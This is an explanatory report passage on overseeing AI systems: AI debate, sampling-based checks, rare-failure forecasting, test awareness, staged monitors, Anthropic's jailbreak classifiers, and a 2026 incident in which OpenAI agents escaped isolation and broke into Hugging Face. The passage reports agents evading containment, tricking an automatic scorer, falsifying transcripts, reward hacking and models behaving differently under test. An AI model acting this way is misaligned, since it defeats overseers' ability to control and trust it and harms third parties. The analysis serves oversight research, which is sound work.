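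For a computation with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more for its two inputs and claimed output. Suppose the gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the debater has written 1 for inputs of 1 and 0, the mistake is obvious. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Judging a disputed paragraph of a contract would also take far more effort than judging a logic gate.

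Other researchers are trying to get similar savings without two competing models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods in which the judge questions a single AI.

### Hiding a mistake in a difficult argument

Recording every step can itself take a lot of work. For a large code change, the AI would have to explain how every piece of the code works. A *recursive debate* avoids this by having the writer divide a claim into a few smaller claims. The challenger chooses one to dispute, the writer divides that claim again, and the process continues until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

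A dishonest writer can hide a mistake where neither model can find it. This is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose the writer falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The writer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Either model can use the test to show that at least one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which could take an impractical amount of computing.

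If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor, a challenger who guesses has a 10% chance of choosing it. The writer can then divide the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that every guess was correct is one in a million, so the dishonest writer almost always wins. Obfuscated arguments also appeared in earlier experiments with debate.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to guess. The *prover* divides the problem into smaller claims, and the *estimator* states how likely each is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

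In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can treat exactly one claim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, even though the overall claim that the number is prime is certainly false. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low. If a person could check it, the prover would gain 0.1 points for a true claim and lose 0.9 for a false one, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average, so the prover can no longer profit from a mistake that neither side can find.

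Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average with computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about individual claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

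For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on what most studies find. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. An argument that fails if any one of ten claims is false has a ρ of 10, so if each claim has at most a 5% chance of being false, the argument could have up to a 50% chance of failing.

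The method rejects correct arguments if the prover cannot find a stable way to make them. This is safer than accepting bad arguments, but it could make debate useless for problems where every detail matters. The number of claims per round must also stay small, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computing grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim. A later version of the proof corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

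### What happens when the judge is weaker?

A cheap judge may be much less capable than the model it assesses. Engels and colleagues studied this gap by having language models play four games. One side tried to deceive or escape, while the other tried to stop it:

- In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge chose between two opposing arguments.
- In Backdoor Code, a model looked for malicious behaviour in a program.
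- In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings for deceiving and for overseeing in each game. As in chess, the gap between two ratings gives the probability of winning, so an overseer 400 points behind the deceiver wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability based on people's votes for chatbots' answers.

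In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained little advantage, probably because they argued both sides. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the model writing the backdoor more than the model looking for it. Stronger models' advantage in writing backdoors came mostly from getting more of them to work, since their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

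Engels and colleagues also considered using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps with an 80% chance each would work only 51% of the time. They used their results to calculate the best number of steps for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
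|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, with Debate's settling near 50%.

These percentages are not estimates of how often oversight would fail at an AI company, because the games were simple, the researchers instructed the models to deceive, and the calculation for several steps relied on results from single encounters. Many of the backdoors would also have been obvious to a person. Debate is also weaker if the two debaters cooperate to mislead the judge, because it relies on each having a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

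## What can checking a random sample guarantee?

People can judge a random share of a system's outputs and use the results to estimate how it behaves on the rest. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposed using this kind of sampling to oversee autonomous systems. The system consults a person about a tiny fraction of its decisions, but it always does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

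Christiano's companion essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* puts the decision to consult someone after the system's own decision, which gives these steps:

1. The system predicts what a person would say about a possible action, much as a reward model does.
2. It acts on that prediction.
3. A random draw, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, determines whether a person reviews the decision.
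4. If a person does, the system learns from the verdict and makes better predictions later.

The system doesn't wait for a verdict, so reviewers can take as long as they need. If the machines in a warehouse make 300,000 decisions a day and 0.001% of them are sampled, one reviewer would see three a day and could spend more than two hours on each. A committee could also review them, since a verdict that takes weeks is still useful.

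Christiano thinks a system that understands people well would need few reviews. If it has heard someone say "please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the person would object to dropping them. A weaker system needs many more examples and will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. Christiano suggests recording some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and testing whether the system or a human overseer better predicts their conclusions.

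### Why the draw has to be unpredictable

If a system could predict which outputs people would check, it could behave well on those and badly on the others. Choosing the outputs unpredictably prevents this. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, 500 of them bad, and people check a random 1%. They will see about 10,000 outputs, about five of them bad. Apart from chance variation, the failure rate is 0.05% among both the checked and the unchecked outputs.

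Christiano says random sampling gives a "formal guarantee" that the data people label does not noticeably differ from the data they don't label. Stored labels don't provide this guarantee, because they describe an older model or older requests. If people keep checking a random share of current outputs, any new kind of failure appears in their sample at the same rate as in the outputs they don't check.

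The guarantee covers only the average. It does not prevent any particular failure, because the review happens after the system has acted. It also assumes that reviewers judge correctly and that the review takes place. An agent could escape review of a sampled action by deleting its activity logs. Christiano acknowledges that every form of oversight needs the system to "go along with it", and that a flexible system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so.

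### How many failures happen before a reviewer sees one?

Let ε be the share of outputs that people check and q the share that are failures. The draw ignores whether an output is bad, so the probability that an output is both a failure and checked is ε × q. An event with that probability takes 1/(εq) outputs to occur, on average. By then:

- reviewers have read ε × 1/(εq) = 1/q outputs
- the system has produced q × 1/(εq) = 1/ε failures, including the one they caught.

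With Christiano's check rate of 0.001% and a failure rate of one in a million, reviewers catch the first failure after an average of 100 billion outputs. By then they have read one million outputs, and 100,000 failures have occurred. At its 2025 rate of 2.5 billion replies a day, ChatGPT would produce 100 billion in 40 days. Checking 0.001% of those replies at five minutes each would take about 260 full-time reviewers.

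The table shows the effect of checking more often when the failure rate stays at one in a million.

| Share checked | Outputs before the first catch | Outputs reviewed | Failures by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 100 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
| 100% | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |

On average, the number of outputs people must review to find the first failure depends only on how rare failures are. Checking a larger share of outputs therefore takes no more reviewing per discovery, but it finds failures sooner. It also reduces the harm in the meantime, because the average number of failures that get through before one is caught depends only on the share checked.

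These are averages, and actual results vary widely by chance. There is a 37% chance that reviewers will have caught nothing by the average point, and a 5% chance that they will have caught nothing after three times as many outputs, which in the 0.001% case would mean 300,000 uncaught failures. The figures also assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the averages double.

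### What a clean record shows

Suppose reviewers have checked n random outputs and found no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately:

q = 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, a developer who finds no failures in 3,000 random checks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were higher, that many checks would all come back without a failure less than 5% of the time.

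To show that failures occur less than once in a million outputs, reviewers would have to check three million random outputs and find no failures. At five minutes per output, that would take 125 person-years. Even then, ChatGPT could be producing nearly 2,500 failures a day at its 2025 rate of use.

Automated checks allow larger samples but introduce their own errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 replies from its model GPT-5.4. If one kind of failure never occurred in the sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004% on its rate. The researchers set their limit at about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour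 only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds.

The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour, but a failure with a rate just below the limit could still happen about 70,000 times in 2.5 billion replies. The result also depends on how well the audit can detect misbehaviour without a description of it.

### Training on the outputs people checked

A random sample can supply rewards for training as well as measure failures. To make the checked outputs stand in for the rest, the developer divides each checked reward by the probability of checking it and gives every unchecked output a reward of zero. If an output deserves a reward r, its average training reward is:

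ε × (r/ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = r

The training signal is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. If people check every kind of output equally often, the division only changes the scale, but it matters when they check some kinds more than others. Suppose they check 10% of the actions that delete files and 0.001% of everything else. Without the division, deletions would count 10,000 times too heavily relative to other actions, because people check them 10,000 times as often.

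Checking a small random sample makes the rewards noisy. At a check rate of 0.001%, an output that deserves a reward of 1 gets 100,000 if someone checks it and zero otherwise. The average is 1, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, is about 316. To estimate the average to within about 10%, the developer would need 10 million such outputs, of which people would check about 100. A reviewer's mistake is also multiplied by 100,000, so it can push training a long way in the wrong direction.

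### When a developer can afford some failures

In 2021, Christiano described a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few decisions never matter much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may behave badly in a new situation, but people notice and the developer retrains it before it does much harm. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every situation.

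This also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since retraining could not undo either. It does not require every outcome to be harmless, and small changes could still add up to a disaster if people failed to understand them.

Christiano's goal for this setting limits *regret*, which is how much worse the system does in total than a well-behaved model would have done:

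regret = O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can matter, measured as the difference in value between the best and worst outputs.
- k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in decisions. If k is 100, the system has learned from everything up to 100 decisions ago.
- O(...) means "at most some fixed multiple of" the quantity in brackets.

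The target is reassuring because of the square root. Suppose the worst possible mistake costs $1, the delay is 100 decisions and the fixed multiple is 1.

| Decisions | Total regret allowed | Regret per decision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| 100 million | $1 million | 1 cent |
| 10 billion | $10 million | 0.1 cents |

The total keeps growing, but much more slowly than the number of decisions. A system that made the worst mistake every time would lose $10 billion over 10 billion decisions, a thousand times the amount allowed.

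Now suppose a single decision can do $10 billion of damage, for example by shutting down a region's power grid for weeks. Over 10 billion decisions, the same formula allows $100 quadrillion of regret, far more than the world economy produces in a year, so a system could cause such a disaster on its first day and still meet the target.

The allowed regret divided by ρ is k√T, the number of worst-case mistakes the target would permit. In both examples this is 10 million mistakes, whether each costs $1 or $10 billion. Because k√T is never less than one, the target cannot rule out even a single high-stakes failure. Faster retraining reduces k, but it cannot undo permanent harm.

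Checking fewer outputs loosens the limit. In the standard analysis, regret grows in proportion to the noise in the rewards, so checking one output in 100,000 would multiply regret by about 316.

The mathematical argument also assumes that the training loss is *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, so that repeated small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. A neural network's loss has a far more complicated shape, and no comparable proof exists for it. Christiano expected a similar result anyway, because difficulties in training would also limit the well-behaved model used for comparison. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

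### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A developer needs to know the risk of a high-stakes failure before the first one happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in large-scale use from small tests in which none occurred.

Their method relies on a model giving different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They measured it for many prompts, either by sampling answers repeatedly or by reading off the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer.

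They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. In their data, the logarithm of this probability usually moved towards zero by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60.

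The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Their method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

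Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are good enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but not to certify that it will never happen. The largest tests covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the forecasts used. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

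### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular token. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one occurrence. To find the correct probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs.

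The more accurate approach was *importance sampling*. It deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the event, then corrects for having done so:

true probability = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, and q(x) is its probability under the altered sampling. Suppose the altered sampling makes every dangerous input 100,000 times as likely, and 100 out of 1,000 samples cause the event. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000, so the event's estimated probability is 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to see the event once.

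Importance sampling only works if the search finds the dangerous inputs. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, a search that never finds the password will estimate the risk as zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating the probability from the model's internal activity, without finding any examples of the misbehavior. They split each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings could produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the two parts may not be independent, which can bias the estimate.

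Later researchers studied whole answers instead of single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that had received safety training. When they took Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each request, only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Even an innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

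Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then applying the same correction. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while ordinary sampling needed ten to twenty times as many. An AI judged the answers in these experiments. People spending five minutes on each answer would need 42 hours per request, compared with 400 to 800 hours for ordinary sampling.

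Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event and sampled from that copy. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. These events were the easiest kind to verify, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

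All these methods require the failure to be defined in a way that a program or an AI judge can apply. They can estimate how often a model will give a certain kind of dangerous answer, but they cannot search for a failure nobody has thought of. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### When a model can recognise a test

When developers review a random sample of a model's real work, the model has no sign of which tasks they will check, because the tasks are the same whether or not anyone reviews them later. Developers cannot rely on this method for high-stakes failures, because they would find the failures only after they had happened. They test the model in artificial situations instead, but a model that recognises these situations could behave differently in them than in real use.

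Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.01% of tests. They would have a 74% chance of seeing none in 3,000 tests. If they saw none, the rule of three would wrongly put the failure rate below 0.1%.

Current models can recognise many tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The scores depended partly on which model had written the real transcripts,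 so the researchers adjusted for this where they could.

OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the same model's behaviour. In each group of conventional tests, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

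Model outputs also include unprompted remarks about being tested. Fortune (2025) reported such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. According to OpenAI, when Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

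Such remarks reveal only some of models' awareness of being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models studied.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and others on whether models comply with requests differently when they think they are being observed. Only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1%. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and others in which models' expressed awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

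However, Li and colleagues describe several experiments in which researchers changed the internal activity associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too. OpenAI says test awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or recklessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

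More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but some tasks are themselves evidence of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), about tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test, however convincing the details are.

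Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead. They took a conversation from an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, almost the same as for real conversations. Replays predicted most rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of two to five, but they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

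Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a simulator has to imitate the files, programs and websites that the agent uses. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original work, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model showed awareness, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement.

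Even perfectly realistic replays cover only a sample of conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations may also never lead a new model to use abilities that earlier models lacked.

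## How are deployed systems checked when people cannot read everything?

Developers usually check a deployed model in stages. A monitor that costs little to run reads every output, a stronger and slower model reads whatever the monitor flags, and people read what that model still flags. Random spot checks can estimate how often a model fails, but monitoring has to find the individual harmful outputs, preferably before they do damage.

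Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. *Recall* is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs it flags. When harmful outputs are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many flagged outputs people have to review.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a model produces one billion outputs a day, less than half of ChatGPT's volume in 2025, and one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

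| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Produced | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 |

The monitor misses only ten harmful outputs, but it raises about a million flags, and only one flag in about 1,000 is a real case. If a person needs two minutes to judge each flag, reviewing them all takes about 33,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly 4,200 people. Reading every output would take a thousand times as long, but reviewing the flags alone still requires more labour than most companies could supply.

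The share of flags that are real is:

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmful. With p at one in a million, raising the recall to 100% would find ten more cases a day and leave the reviewers' workload almost unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the work to about 3,400 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate, for half of the flagged outputs to be harmful.

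### What a second stage saves and loses

Suppose a stronger model rereads the million flagged outputs before any person sees them, and keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. People then have to judge about 940 real cases and 10,000 false alarms. This takes about 365 hours of work a day, which requires 46 people instead of nearly 4,200.

Using the stronger model only in the second stage also saves computing. If checking an output with that model cost as much as producing it, checking every output would double the developer's computing bill, while checking only the 0.1% that the first stage flags would add 0.1%.

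To achieve this saving, the second model dismisses about 50 real cases a day that the first monitor caught. Together with the ten that the first monitor missed, about 60 harmful outputs a day now get through. Adding stages can only lower recall, because each stage receives only what the previous one passed on. If the human reviewers also overlook 10% of the real cases they receive, overall recall is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 85%, and about 150 harmful outputs a day get through.

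Some of that loss may be worth accepting to keep reviewers attentive. A reviewer who judges 240 flags in an eight-hour day would find a real case about once every four days with the first monitor alone, and about 20 a day with the second stage added. Reviewers who almost never find a real case may start to assume that the next flag is false too.

The second model's false-alarm rate could be higher than 1%, because it checks outputs that another monitor has already flagged, and these are harder to clear than ordinary ones. If the second model wrongly kept 10% of them, people would have to judge about 101,000 flags a day, which would again require more than 400 reviewers.

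False alarms are much easier to measure than recall. People can read a sample of the flagged outputs and count how many are harmless. To count the misses, they would have to search the unflagged outputs. In the example with one monitor, one in 100 million of those is harmful, so finding a single miss by random sampling would take about 1,700 person-years on average. Developers therefore estimate recall by attacking their own systems or planting known harmful examples. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those attacks and examples resemble real misuse.

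### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for a monitor of this kind. Its classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they block an exchange automatically instead of sending it to a reviewer. They are mainly meant to stop *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's safety training. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons.

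The first prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version reduced both costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that version with its successor:

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, down from 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts |
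| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two results against attacks come from different kinds of test, so they do not show how much recall improved. The successor's false-alarm figure comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the figure for its compute use is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic first tried a single classifier that read each answer together with the request. It let through fewer than half as many successful attacks in human testing, but it needed 50% more computing. Anthropic reduced the computing by using two stages. A small classifier now screens everything, and a larger system makes the final decision about whatever the first one flags. The first stage can have more false alarms than before, because a flag no longer automatically leads to a refusal.

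The first stage is a *linear probe* of the model's internal activity. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it produces each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and flags the exchange if the total is high enough. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these numbers than the text of an answer.

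*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes were about as robust as small separate classifiers against a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The two detected different signs of harm, so combining them worked better than using either alone, and the second stage uses both. A fixed collection cannot show how well the probes would withstand attackers who had studied them. Anthropic's human testing is better evidence of that, because nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) in more than 1,700 hours.

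A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is half the rate in the example above, but at a billion requests a day it would still mean 500,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 3.8 million for the earlier version. Reviewing each of those 500,000 for two minutes would take about 17,000 hours. Anthropic avoids that work by letting the classifiers decide. This is tolerable when a mistake means someone doesn't get an answer about chemistry, but it would be harder to accept if each mistake shut down a long piece of work.

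The classifiers also cover only a few subjects. An agent that deleted the wrong database would not trigger a monitor designed to recognise weapons. To catch such actions, a developer needs monitors that cover a much wider range of misbehaviour, and it becomes harder to define what counts as harmful.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

To prevent high-stakes failures, an agent can ask its user before doing anything risky. The user then becomes the monitor and faces the same base-rate problem.

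Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. At 30 seconds per request, reading them all takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and the user will see a harmful one about every 50 days. On nearly all days, approving everything without looking gives the same results as reading carefully and takes less time. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention under these conditions.

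Almost every request deserves approval, so users can have a high approval rate even if they read each request carefully. The important number is the share of harmful requests that users would refuse. Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary work that a developer would have to plant some to measure this share.

Code review gives indirect evidence that attention declines under a heavy load. At the company that He and colleagues followed, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

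OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model handles some of these approvals. The second model examines any action that needs special permissions before it runs. If the action looks risky, the model blocks it or asks the user. The user therefore sees fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention.

OpenAI later tried auto-review on records of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Whether people would keep auto-review switched on also depends on how often it interrupts harmless work.

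### How OpenAI missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them without the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face and later took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

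METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been unable to contact one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with the safety group Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined an attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

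OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Caused unusual activity on the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test but decided that the test could continue |
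| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Broke into part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A security tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | Still had access to OpenAI's systems | Responders began removing that access and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

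The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, more than three weeks had passed since the June alert, and about eight weeks since staff first saw the warning signs.

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system without identifying whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's link to the break-in emerged only after its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

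The June alert shows that a monitor can detect misbehaviour without prompting anyone to stop it. The tool flagged real misbehaviour, and investigators correctly identified the source but judged that it did not justify stopping the test. In July, responders dealt with the damage to the shared service, but the senior staff in charge of incidents did not realise that agents were coordinating. Each team had part of the evidence, and nobody had combined it.

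Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices.

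Hugging Face had a similar problem with its alerts. Several of its security tools detected signs of the attack, but its systems did not rank the alerts as urgent enough for anyone to connect them while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company then had 17,600 actions to reconstruct, and it used AI for much of the work because doing it by hand was impractical.

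Speed mattered even after the alert had reached the right people. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes later, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. Responders began to remove the agents' access in the first hours of 20 July. That half-day delay was too long in this case, though it would be short for most human oversight.

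### Investigating an incident too large to read

People could not read all the evidence afterwards either. METR sent two people, and Redwood Research one, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day reading only the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, all extremely long.

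The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI models, which they called "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They warned that their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. Although this effort to understand one week of behaviour was unusually well resourced, most of its detailed findings depend on AI judges that people could only partly check.

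METR found that agents had falsified some of the commands or results shown in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although every case it saw was small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its own graders and monitors use. The two findings may refer to different records. The difference matters because a monitor that reads an altered record can miss an action it would otherwise have recognised.

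OpenAI also went back through millions of recorded runs from training and testing. It found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed systems they were not supposed to use over the training runs behind the research model. Some had received a reward for work completed this way, so the training had strengthened the behaviour. Much of this was explicit in the models' written reasoning. A person who read the right transcript in May could have recognised the problem, but nothing had flagged it for review.

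### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

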